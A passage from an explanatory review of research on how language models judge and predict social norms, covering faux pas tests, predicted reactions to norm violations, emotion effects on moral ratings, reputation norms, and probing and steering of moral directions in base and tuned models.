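Both GPT models had recognised that the remark would hurt Jill. In nearly all their mistakes, they answered that the story did not give enough information about what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right. Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it, possibly because OpenAI had trained it not to make things up.

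LLaMA2's success on the original test was misleading. The right answer there is always "no", so a model can get full marks by always assuming the speaker is ignorant. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's words suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. LLaMA2 did not distinguish the neutral version from the one that suggested knowledge, whereas GPT-4 and people did.

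The researchers also asked whether anyone in the stories had said something they should not have. This is close to asking whether someone broke a norm. The table shows how often the answer was yes.

| Version of the story | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The speaker seems not to know (faux pas) | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 19% | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| The speaker seems to know | 30% | 28% | 88% | 100% |

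All three models found every faux pas, but only GPT-4 could also usually tell when there wasn't one. Compared against the neutral versions of the stories, GPT-4's Youden's J was about 0.85, while people scored 0.65, GPT-3.5 0.29 and LLaMA2 0. There were only six stories, so GPT-4's lead over people may not hold for others.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, tested models on 12,383 multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren, mostly from an American online learning platform. GPT-3.5 answered 89.4% correctly and LLaMA2-70B-Chat 84.2%, compared with 38.4% for guessing. These figures are weak evidence about everyday norms, because more than four fifths of the questions test language skills, such as telling a fact from an opinion. Others require choosing which of four sentences is an example of a law. The human benchmark of 90 is the platform's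 threshold for mastering a skill, not a measured average, and the platform does not calculate that score as a simple percentage of correct answers.

### Newer models on such tests

Newer models have largely overcome some of the older weaknesses in theory of mind. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a character has a false belief about which container holds an object, and the model estimates where the character will look. GPT-5 gave the right container a probability of about 100% in every condition. The older GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

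*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It used established tests and versions with altered prompts, and concluded that reasoning makes models less sensitive to changes to the prompts. Reasoning may be less useful for predicting what people think is appropriate. When Amin and colleagues turned on reasoning, the models' predictions did not reliably improve and were sometimes much worse. The models tended to apply a definition of toxicity to a comment instead of estimating how many people would object to it.

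Published tests of social judgment tend to cover older models. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Faux Pas Test in English and German, but only to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *SocialEval* (2025), a test of social intelligence, found that GLM-4, a Chinese model, scored 75% in Chinese and 69% in English, compared with about 80% and 79% for the average person. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on everyday norms in 90 societies and found them unreliable on how those societies differ.

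### Whether text alone can teach norms

Strimling and colleagues conclude from their results that the strongest theories of embodied cognition are wrong. Theories of embodied cognition hold that people understand concepts through what they perceive and do with their bodies, and the strongest imply that nobody can understand social life without taking part in it. Language models have never attended a church service or a job interview, but they can predict what Americans think of behaviour there. Strimling and colleagues infer that text contains enough information to teach norms to this level.

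Milder theories are compatible with the results, because they accept that people can learn about social life from other people's descriptions, and the text that models learn from was written mostly by people with bodies. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes a related view of models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", since so many people contributed to their training data. This would help to explain why models are so good at predicting averages, as their training data describes millions of lives and each participant has lived only one.

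Strimling and colleagues tentatively suggest that the shared errors might show where text is not enough. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contains a clearer example from work on theory of mind. According to the book, some models fail on stories about transparent bags because they have never seen such a bag, not because they cannot keep track of beliefs. But when Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to a total of 757 people, the participants also failed on half of the alterations. A mistake on such a story is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks something only a body can provide.

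A more serious problem is that all four models in the study of everyday norms had been through post-training. Strimling and colleagues credit the models' success to learning from patterns in text rather than from explicit instruction and social feedback, but post-training provides both instruction and feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also learned from images, audio and video. The study is good evidence that a system without a body can learn to predict norms, but it cannot show how much of that ability came from learning to predict text.

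The five models that took the situational judgment test were also commercial chatbots, which their developers had trained to converse with people. In an interview in PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, however, the researchers said that the models had not been explicitly trained for social settings, and that text must therefore contain social conventions as readable patterns.

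Yuan and colleagues compared a chat model with its base model. LLaMA2-70B-Chat scored 38.6 percentage points higher than the base model, which implies that the base model got about 46% right. They attribute the gain to human feedback, which they think helps models understand social norms. The gain could also come from post-training that taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions, since a base model may continue the text without choosing an option.

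Post-training can also make answers more consistent without making them more accurate on average. Amin and colleagues compared how well base and post-trained versions of Ministral 3, a family of open models, predicted which comments people would find toxic. Post-training reduced the variance of the predictions to about a tenth of the base models' variance, but generally increased their bias.

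## Predicting how people feel and act after a norm violation

Predicting what happens after someone runs a blender at 5 am takes more than knowing that it is rude. The neighbour upstairs may knock on the door, complain to a friend at work or put in earplugs. The blender owner's sister, who is staying the night, may be embarrassed on the owner's behalf. The neighbours also have expectations about these reactions. They might approve if the sister told the owner to stop, but find it strange if a passer-by rang the bell to do so.

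### Norms about enforcing norms

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, used "metanorm" for a willingness to punish people who fail to punish a violation. The stories by Chowdhury and colleagues test metanorms in this narrow sense. Researchers now also use the word more broadly, for expectations about any reaction to a violation, including no reaction.

Metanorms in this broader sense differ between countries. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people about ten scenarios, such as someone listening to music through headphones at a funeral. Participants rated the behaviour and four responses to it: an angry remark, gossip, avoiding the person in future and doing nothing. Across countries, people generally rated punishment as more appropriate when they rated the behaviour as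 less appropriate. But in countries where people were less accepting of physical confrontation and avoidance, they were more accepting of gossip, so the severity of a violation is not enough to predict the response.

People can learn metanorms by watching others. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to 17 violations. Participants then saw other people's responses to 22 new violations, which were mostly one kind of punishment, such as gossip. When they judged the original 17 again, they chose that punishment more often, although they had never seen anyone apply it to those cases. A language model trained on text has to learn such patterns from descriptions, and people may describe open confrontations more often than occasions when everyone kept quiet.

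### 450 violations and three kinds of observer

Rai and colleagues built a dataset called NormReact to test whether models know American metanorms. They took 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101 in which the accompanying rule condemned the behaviour, about 90 for each moral foundation. Each situation had a version with a man and one with a woman, such as James or Patricia wearing a friend's underwear. The person's gender made no clear difference to the answers.

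Each of the 871 raters judged three scenarios, which gave about six ratings per situation, or three per version. The raters said how the violator would feel, and how three groups of observers would feel and act: family and close friends, coworkers and acquaintances, and strangers. They also said what the observers should do. The possible reactions ranged from physical confrontation to celebration, and included doing nothing.

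| Raters' answers about observers | Family and close friends | Strangers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does nothing | 22% | 60% |
| Confronts the violator, verbally or physically | 35% | 8% |
| Feels anger, contempt or disgust | 47% | 65% |
| Feels shame or guilt | 19% | 9% |

For coworkers and acquaintances, the share for doing nothing was 38%. The raters expected strangers to condemn the violator more than close friends would, but to act on it less. A stranger may be disgusted by James and still think his underwear is a matter for his family. A model that predicts punishment only from the observer's anger or disgust will therefore overestimate how much strangers will punish.

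### Too much gossip and too little shame

Rai and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). These were the latest models in their families at the time, but there are now newer ones.

All six models tended to predict gossip and verbal confrontation too often. The open models had the largest error, overpredicting gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66%. GPT-OSS and the three commercial models shifted towards inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation, which is harsher. People preferred restraint on both questions. They expected gossip but did not approve of it, and the models partly reproduced this distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms.

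The models also predicted little shame or guilt among observers. For family and close friends, they put the combined share at about 4–11%, compared with 19% for people. For everyone else, the models' share was negligible. A sister who is ashamed of the blender's owner may apologise to the neighbours or quietly ask the owner to wait until eight. A simulation of the building in which observers only condemn would leave out these attempts to repair the damage.

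Predictions of the violator's own feelings were better. People's answers included shame 19% of the time and guilt 22%. The commercial models' answers included shame 13–17% of the time and guilt 19–27%, while the open models overestimated both emotions.

Misjudging the behaviour cannot explain all these errors. GPT-5.2 and Gemini gave the situations about the same ratings for wrongness and inappropriateness as people did, so they could recognise a violation much better than they could predict the reaction to it. The open models rated the behaviour as more wrong than people did, which may explain part of their harshness, while Claude rated it as less wrong than people did.

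### Similar F1 scores with opposite errors

Rai and colleagues also reduced the reactions to whether the observer would impose any sanction, counting gossip, confrontation, telling an authority and staying away as sanctions. One passage in the paper gives the models' average F1 as 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for coworkers and acquaintances, and 0.48 for strangers. The next passage gives 0.69 for close ties and 0.56 for coworkers and acquaintances. Both sets of figures show worse performance for more distant relationships, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

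Even a large drop would be hard to interpret, because F1 depends on the base rate. A program that always predicts a sanction has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the base rate *p*, so

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

If every answer other than "do nothing" counted as a sanction, the share of sanctions, *p*, would be 0.78 for close ties, 0.62 for coworkers and acquaintances, and 0.40 for strangers. The program that always predicts a sanction would then have F1 scores of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.57, a fall about as steep as the models'. These base rates are approximate because a few answers were praise and using the most common answer for each scenario ignores disagreement among raters. The mismatch between predicted and expected reactions is better evidence than the fall in F1 that the models have a problem with strangers.

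F1 also doesn't show whether a model predicts a reaction too often or too rarely. Rai and colleagues report precision and recall for Claude's and Llama's predictions about strangers, which give similar F1 scores. Both scores are far above the 0.48 average for strangers' actions, so they probably concern strangers' emotions (whether they would feel anger, contempt or disgust). The lower half of the table is based on the assumption that strangers would feel one of these emotions in 65 of 100 scenarios, the same share as in people's answers.

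| Predictions about strangers | Claude 4.5 Opus | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Condemning reactions found, out of 65 | 47 | 62 |
| False alarms, out of 35 | 12 | 28 |
| Youden's J | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Claude misses about a quarter of the condemning reactions. Llama finds nearly all of them, but would also predict condemnation in 28 of the 35 scenarios where people expected none. Llama's F1 is slightly higher than Claude's, but a program that always predicted condemnation would score almost the same as Llama, at 0.79. On these assumptions, Claude is much better at distinguishing scenarios where people expected condemnation from those where they didn't.

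### Expected reactions and reported ones

NormReact compares models with people's expectations, which may be wrong. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how strictly others enforce norms. If the raters did so too, the models are even further from real behaviour than the results suggest. The Quebec participants' answers fit this possibility. Before seeing anyone else's choices, they said they would do nothing in 73% of cases, gossip in 12%, confront the person in 10% and avoid them in 5%. However, 293 of the 314 participants were women, and all were imagining their reactions.

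For the diary study *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked 257 Dutch people over two weeks about violations they had experienced or seen. In 1,236 daily reports, participants had gossiped about the offender in 44% of cases, confronted them in 35% and avoided them in 35%, with more than one reaction allowed. These figures do not give the rate for violations in general, because people probably notice and remember the violations that bother them most, and victims were much more likely than onlookers to confront the offender. Still, they make frequent gossip seem more realistic than the answers in NormReact do.

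The diaries also support the raters' view that closeness matters. Participants were more likely to confront people they valued highly, and more likely to gossip about or avoid people they valued less. Confrontation was much rarer when one stranger had wronged another. How often people punish violations depends heavily on which violations a study includes, so the evidence that the models fail to adjust properly for closeness is stronger than the evidence that they are generally harsh.

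### Possible causes of the harshness

Rai and colleagues suggest three causes: training text may contain more moral outrage than everyday restraint, post-training may reward decisive answers with a clear moral message, and safety policies may push models towards open condemnation. A general tendency to answer "violation" could have a similar effect, at least in the models that also overrated how wrong the behaviour was.

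All six models had been through post-training, so the study cannot show whether the bias comes from that stage or from pretraining, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge. They also used only one wording of the prompt. They expect the results to hold with other wordings because the predictions varied systematically with social distance, but they did not test this.

They worry that people who ask a chatbot how others will react could come to believe their community is harsher than it is. The owner of the blender might then avoid the neighbours for weeks when an apology would have been enough.

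### Models as punishers

Experiments have found related problems when models decide whether to punish others. In third-party punishment, an observer of an unfair act can pay to punish the person responsible. *Outraged AI* (2025) compares 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults across 796,100 decisions. In both groups, unfairness led to stronger negative emotion, which led to more punishment. But the models punished in an almost all-or-none way and gave less weight to the cost than people did. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were more sensitive to cost than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

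NormReact contains a similar pattern. In people's answers, the probability of a sanction rose gradually with the strength of the observer's emotion, but several models predicted a sanction almost every time once the emotion was moderately strong. These models linked anger to punishment but underestimated how often angry people let a violation go.

Punishment can also affect groups of models differently from groups of people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports results from a public-goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared fund. Eight of eleven models made first-round contributions close to those of people. Letting players pay to punish others raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell most steeply in the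 models that punished most. Human-like first-round contributions are therefore poor evidence that a model will respond to punishment as people do.

### The same act with a different feeling

Neuman and Cohen inferred norm violations from emotions. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, kept the act the same and changed the emotion. They took 4,678 morally disputed situations from the part of Social Chemistry drawn from the Reddit forum about who was in the wrong. GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion for each situation and wrote a version with each, adding only a few words. For example, one narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse".

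Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. Four people did the same for 100 of the situations. The table shows the average change in rating from the original version.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Negative emotion, without remorse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | −1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
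| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Average of four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not given |

Positive emotions led six of the seven models to rate acts as more acceptable, and negative emotions led five to rate them as less acceptable. The changes were small for GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

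Remorse was the main exception among the negative emotions, since it usually made an act more acceptable. Relief and pride sometimes made acts less acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows that the narrator recognises the wrong, while relief implies that they expected trouble. All four people also rated acts more favourably when the narrator felt remorse, and tended to rate them less favourably when the narrator felt pride. The models therefore shared some fairly subtle human associations that the valence shortcut cannot explain.

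Anger and disgust consistently lowered the models' ratings but had no consistent effect on people's. Negative emotions changed the four people's average ratings by −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85. If these people were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average person's change would run from about −0.5 to +1.0. Five of the seven models fall inside that interval, Llama-3.1-8B is just outside it, and only Qwen-3-8B is clearly different. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence for the general gap between models and people that Saim and Jiang describe.

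The prompt may also have made the models change their ratings more. According to the paper's appendix, it presented all three versions together, with an instruction to consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability. This could have led a model to rate the versions differently even if it would have rated them the same when given each one separately.

Saim and Jiang ran a second test on 1,008 claims about what people deserve, from the ETHICS dataset. For example, someone can reasonably expect their boyfriend to take them to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because they cheated on him. After Saim and Jiang added an emotion, the models sometimes rated the unreasonable claims in a group above the reasonable ones, reversing their original order. The order reversed in up to 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 3–4% for GPT-5.1. Some reversals may be chance variation,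 since Saim and Jiang do not report how often the order changed when a model rated the same claims twice.

### Reputations for helping and refusing

People also judge one another by how they treat someone who has behaved badly. Suppose the owner of the blender, who now has a bad reputation in the building, asks a neighbour for help moving a sofa. The others may see a refusal as unkind or fair, and agreement as generous or too soft.

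Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, put such cases to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. All are much older than the leading models of late 2026. Each prompt gave the recipient's reputation and described someone who helped or refused to help. The model then had to call that person "good" or "bad". With 16 names there are 16 × 15 ordered pairs of people, and the researchers combined these with two actions, two reputations, nine contexts and five phrasings:

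16 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 9 × 5 = 43,200 prompts

All the models except Llama 2 7B agreed that helping a recipient with a good reputation is good and refusing is bad. They disagreed about recipients with a bad reputation. The table shows four well-known norms for this case. For each norm, it also gives the share of interactions in which people cooperated when Pires and colleagues simulated a population that followed it.

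| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Image score | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing. They approved of helping a bad person but varied in how often they accepted a refusal to help one. Newer and larger models in a family tended to be closer to simple standing, which takes more account of the recipient's reputation. Among the exceptions, Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no consistent rule for bad recipients. The models' verdicts also varied with the context and, to a lesser extent, with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested.

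Stern judging comes closest to a metanorm in Axelrod's sense, because it condemns people who help a wrongdoer instead of refusing. Most of the models did not apply it. They might accept the neighbour's refusal to carry the sofa, but they would not blame a neighbour who helped. Predicting that observers will punish a violation is different from blaming observers who don't, so this result need not conflict with the harshness in NormReact. The two studies also used different models.

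In the simulation, people could always help, never help or help only those with a good reputation, and they tended to copy whichever strategy gave better results. The figures in the table are for the case where everyone shares the same view of each person's reputation. When people form private opinions instead, cooperation under a norm close to stern judging falls almost to zero. Two neighbours who disagree about the blender's owner will also disagree about anyone who helps with the sofa, so disagreements spread. Image score is less affected because it ignores the recipient's reputation. The simulation also assumes that everyone consults the same model and adopts its verdict. Pires and colleagues have not tested this assumption with real people.

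The researchers also added instructions to some models' prompts. Asking a model to imagine itself in the helper's place made Phi-4 more accepting of refusals and Llama 3.1 8B stricter. When given the goal of maximising cooperation, all the models tested moved towards the image score norm. In the simulation, that norm works best when reputations are private, but it produces less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when they are public.

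## Base models and the inside of models

Nearly all the models compared with people had been through post-training, so their scores do not show how much a model can learn about norms just by predicting text. Base models offer a more direct test, but their answers can be misleading because they have not been trained to answer questions. Researchers therefore use methods that do not depend on a single plain answer. They search for the set of answers that fits together best according to the model, or they examine the numbers the model calculates while processing a text.

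### A direction from wrong to right

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral judgments in BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. BERT was trained to fill in missing words in books and English Wikipedia, and had not been turned into an assistant. The researchers used SBERT, a version of BERT with some further training on pairs of sentences. It turns each sentence into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Sentences with similar meanings usually have points close together.

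The researchers took 54 verbs, such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", and put each one into a set of questions, such as "Should I lie?" They averaged the vectors of a verb's questions, which left one point per verb. Then they applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. "Kill" and "murder" lay towards one end of this direction, and "congratulate" and "smile" towards the other. Any other phrase gets a score from its position along the same line:

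score = **u** · **m** = *u*₁*m*₁ + *u*₂*m*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*m*ₙ

Here **u** is the phrase's vector and **m** is the direction, scaled to length 1. Dividing by the most extreme score, which belonged to "killing people", puts all the results between −1 and 1.

"Killing time" scored 0.4, so the score depends on more than the verb. Across all the questions, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 people in Germany and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. Some scores were far off. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, although the online participants rated it 0.8, and "helping old people" scored barely above neutral. The direction identified the acceptable situation in 84% of 966 pairs from ETHICS, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, compared with 50% for guessing.

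The analysis used no labels of right or wrong, but the choice of verbs made a moral direction much more likely to emerge. Schramowski and colleagues used an earlier moral score to choose a set of very good, very bad and neutral actions. The largest difference among such verbs is likely to be moral or emotional. When the researchers used random verbs instead, the resulting direction correlated only moderately or not at all with people's answers. BERT's vectors therefore contain information about what people approve of, but approval is not the main difference among the vectors for actions in general. The direction may also largely reflect valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an action is), since actions such as murder are both wrong and unpleasant.

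### Letting a base model label its own examples

Alizadeh and colleagues tested four open base models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B (8B means 8 billion parameters). They drew 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and had the models mark each one as true or false. When asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than chance, even with a prompt designed to make base models behave like assistants. Llama-3.1-70B got about 75% right. The chat versions of the two Llama models scored roughly eight percentage points higher than the base versions.

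Taken alone, these results would suggest that post-training teaches models a fair amount about norms. But the researchers also tried Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm from 2025 that labels a whole collection of items together and has no access to the right answers. It looks for labels that predict one another and do not contradict one another. In outline, it maximises

score = *w* × Σ ln P(label of item *i* | item *i*, all the other items and their labels) − penalty for contradictions

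where the sum runs over all the items and *w* sets the weight of the first part.

Suppose the collection contains four claims: that it is rude to run a blender at 5 am, polite to quit without notice, kind to visit a sick friend, and fine to read a friend's diary. The labels "true, false, true, false" follow a pattern, so a base model given any three of the labelled claims may assign the fourth label a probability of 0.9 (all the probabilities in this example are invented). The sum of the log probabilities is then 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If the labels are scrambled, each might have a probability of only 0.4 given the others, and the sum falls to −3.7. The algorithm would select the first set, although it isn't told which claims people accept.

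There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm improves them gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few items.
2. It picks an item, either a new one or one that already has a label, and proposes a label for it.
3. If the proposal contradicts another label, it tries the combinations that are consistent and keeps the best. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.
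4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, so that a bad start does not trap it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has labelled the collection.

In searches of this kind, the usual probability of accepting a change that lowers the score by *d* is exp(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls over time. A drop of 1 has a 61% chance of acceptance when *T* is 2, but less than 2% when *T* is 0.25.

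After this search, each of the four base models gave the same label as people to at least 81% of the Norm Bank claims. They outperformed the chat versions, including those given many labelled examples in their prompts. The base models meet both of the stricter conditions for an untaught model, since they had no post-training and saw no human labels for the task.

The gains on ETHICS varied with the type of question. The table gives accuracy for the base models before and after the search.

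| Task and model | Simply asked | After the search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commonsense morality, Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality, Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duty and justice, Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Duty and justice, Llama-3.1-70B | under 80% | 94% |
| More pleasant outcome, Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| More pleasant outcome, Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |
| More pleasant outcome, Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |

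Alizadeh and colleagues give the sample as 2,024 items in one place and 1,024 per task in another, but sampling error would be a few points at most either way.

Training the base models further on their own labels made them slightly more accurate. On the Norm Bank, three of the four then did slightly better than models trained on human labels. The two groups are not quite equivalent, because the paper describes the models trained on human labels as chat models.

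The search also reduced errors on a test of social bias, from about 12% for base models and 10% for chat models to 4%. The test pairs 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, as in the statement that women have the right to equal pay. Because the right answer hardly ever depends on the group, an algorithm that rewards predictable labels would tend to give all groups the same answer. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence of moral knowledge than the other results.

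In the last experiment, the researchers used the algorithm's labels to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's answers during post-training. This reward model made the right moral judgment in 71–75% of new cases, almost as often as one trained on human labels. A developer could therefore use what a base model has already learned for part of the teaching in post-training.

### Leaked answers and easy splits

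The base models may have been trained on the answers. Social Chemistry has been public since 2020 and ETHICS since about the same time, years before the four models were released, so their training data may include labelled copies. Alizadeh and colleagues do not report checking for this. Llama-3.1-8B's poor performance when simply asked does not rule it out, because a base model may fail to produce a memorised answer for the same reasons that it fails to produce any other. OLMo 2 would be the easiest model to check, because its developers published its training data.

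Two results suggest that leakage is not the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral reached only 60% on the ETHICS questions about which outcome is more pleasant, although these were just as public as the questions about commonsense morality. This gap would be hard to explain if the models had memorised the dataset evenly. BERT is older than ETHICS, so it cannot have read any of the scenarios, yet it scored 84% on the ETHICS pairs. That is lower than Mistral's 96%, and the two figures come from different tasks, but it shows that text without the answers can teach a model to separate many of these cases.

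The search may also divide the claims by something other than norms, because it rewards any coherent division. Earlier methods that relied on logical consistency alone often failed in this way, since many irrelevant features can satisfy a rule such as "a claim and its opposite get different labels". Internal Coherence Maximization also requires that the labels predict one another, which excludes arbitrary divisions but not divisions by other prominent features. If half the claims were about animals and half about people, the algorithm might sort them by topic.

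In the Norm Bank, the most obvious division may well be between good and bad things in general. That division would match people's moral judgments most of the time, as it did in the 2023 study. The weak results on pleasant outcomes could still fit this explanation, even though a model that had learned only valence should do best there. Those questions compare very similar events, such as two afternoons of hide-and-seek that leave a little brother either giggling or tired enough to nap. A model could easily classify theft as bad and kindness as good without being able to rank those afternoons.

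The researchers also help the algorithm by supplying a collection in which approval is the main thing that varies and by naming the labels "true" and "false". The labels would be almost as predictable if every one were reversed, so the ordinary meaning of those two words probably helps the search choose the right version. The method can bring out knowledge of norms when researchers already know what they are looking for, but it is not evidence that a base model would apply that knowledge without help.

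### Moral foundations in base and tuned models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared the internals of seven base models with those of their tuned versions. The 14 models come from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

For each of the five moral foundations, the researchers used about 200 one-sentence vignettes, such as one in which a girl laughs at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. They started from an established set and had GPT-5-mini write more, which experts then reviewed. A sixth set, used as a control, described breaches of convention that are odd but hardly immoral, such as coming to the office in pyjamas. Because all six sets describe people breaking norms, a direction that only separated good behaviour from bad would not separate the sets from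 one another.

The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the last token (word or part of a word) of every vignette. At each layer of the model, this activity is a vector with thousands of numbers. They then subtracted one average from another:

**v** = average activity for one foundation − average activity for the control set

After scaling **v** to length 1, they could measure how far the activity for any new text lies along it. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the average activity was (0.9, 0.2) for care vignettes and (0.3, 1.0) for the control set. The difference is (0.6, −0.8), which already has length 1. A post about the 5 am blender with activity (0.8, 0.5) would score 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08. The care average scores 0.38 and the control average −0.62, so the blender post is closer to the care average.

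The researchers tested the directions on new material, Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations tended to lie further along the matching direction than the comparison posts did, but the difference was small. For the typical base model, a randomly chosen post about authority was further along than a randomly chosen comparison post in 61% of cases. For loyalty the figure was 56%, and guessing would give 50%. The trained classifier in *The Moral Gap* reached at least 83% on a similar measure with Reddit comments.

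These figures are somewhat too favourable because they come from the best layer of each model, chosen separately for each foundation. But moving from tidy vignettes to Reddit posts is a demanding test. Yu and colleagues call the comparison posts "Social Norm" in some places and "non-moral" in others, so it is unclear what kind of posts they were. If those posts had no moral content, the result shows that base models detect moral talk, but not that they distinguish immoral acts from unconventional ones.

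Scoring the texts with a standard sentiment word list showed no consistent difference in tone between the moral vignettes and the control set, so positive or negative wording is unlikely to explain the directions. Differences in seriousness might explain them, since harming someone is usually worse than breaking a convention. However, sanctity was well separated from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, which a single scale of seriousness would not easily produce. Loyalty and authority were close together in every model. The models therefore distinguish some kinds of moral concern but do not neatly reproduce the five foundations.

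The effect of tuning on these directions varied by model. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts were on the wrong side of the comparison posts at 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations, and tuning reduced this to 4%. Post-training can thus stabilise moral distinctions that are already present in base models. The Olmo 3 checkpoints showed a similar pattern for ratings of emotional situations.

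### Reading a concept and changing it

Being able to read a concept from a model's activity shows that the information is there, but not yet whether the model uses it. For example, activity might differ between texts about care and texts about authority because one set mentions hospitals and the other mentions police officers, and the model's moral answers might depend on something else.

Yu and colleagues therefore also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activity while the model works:

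new activity = old activity + *α***v**

A positive *α* strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The researchers varied the length of the added vector up to 20% of the typical length of the model's activation vectors, then had the models answer a questionnaire about moral values on a five-point scale. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the foundation's score rose almost in proportion to the steering strength.

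The number 68 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer that responded best in each case. Small pushes usually have roughly proportional effects, so even a random direction would probably raise the score at some layer. Yu and colleagues do not report how random directions performed. The size of the effect is more informative. They give a slope of 0.41 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.42 for the tuned one, so the strongest steering moved the scores by about 0.08 and 0.28 points. For Mistral, the shifts were 0.03 for the base version and 0.52 for the tuned one. In the Qwen models, however, the base versions were two to four times as responsive as the tuned ones. Steering did little damage to general knowledge, lowering scores on a broad exam by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

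A better check used a different questionnaire, about personal values, that had not been used to choose the layer. Pushing a model from authority towards care should raise its ratings for helping others and lower those for tradition and conformity. In five of the seven base models, all six relevant scores moved in the predicted direction. In Qwen3 only one did, and in Mistral none did. The six scores overlap, so the result is closer to five successes in seven models than to 31 successes in 42 independent tests. On a single question about political views, only four of the 14 models moved as predicted.

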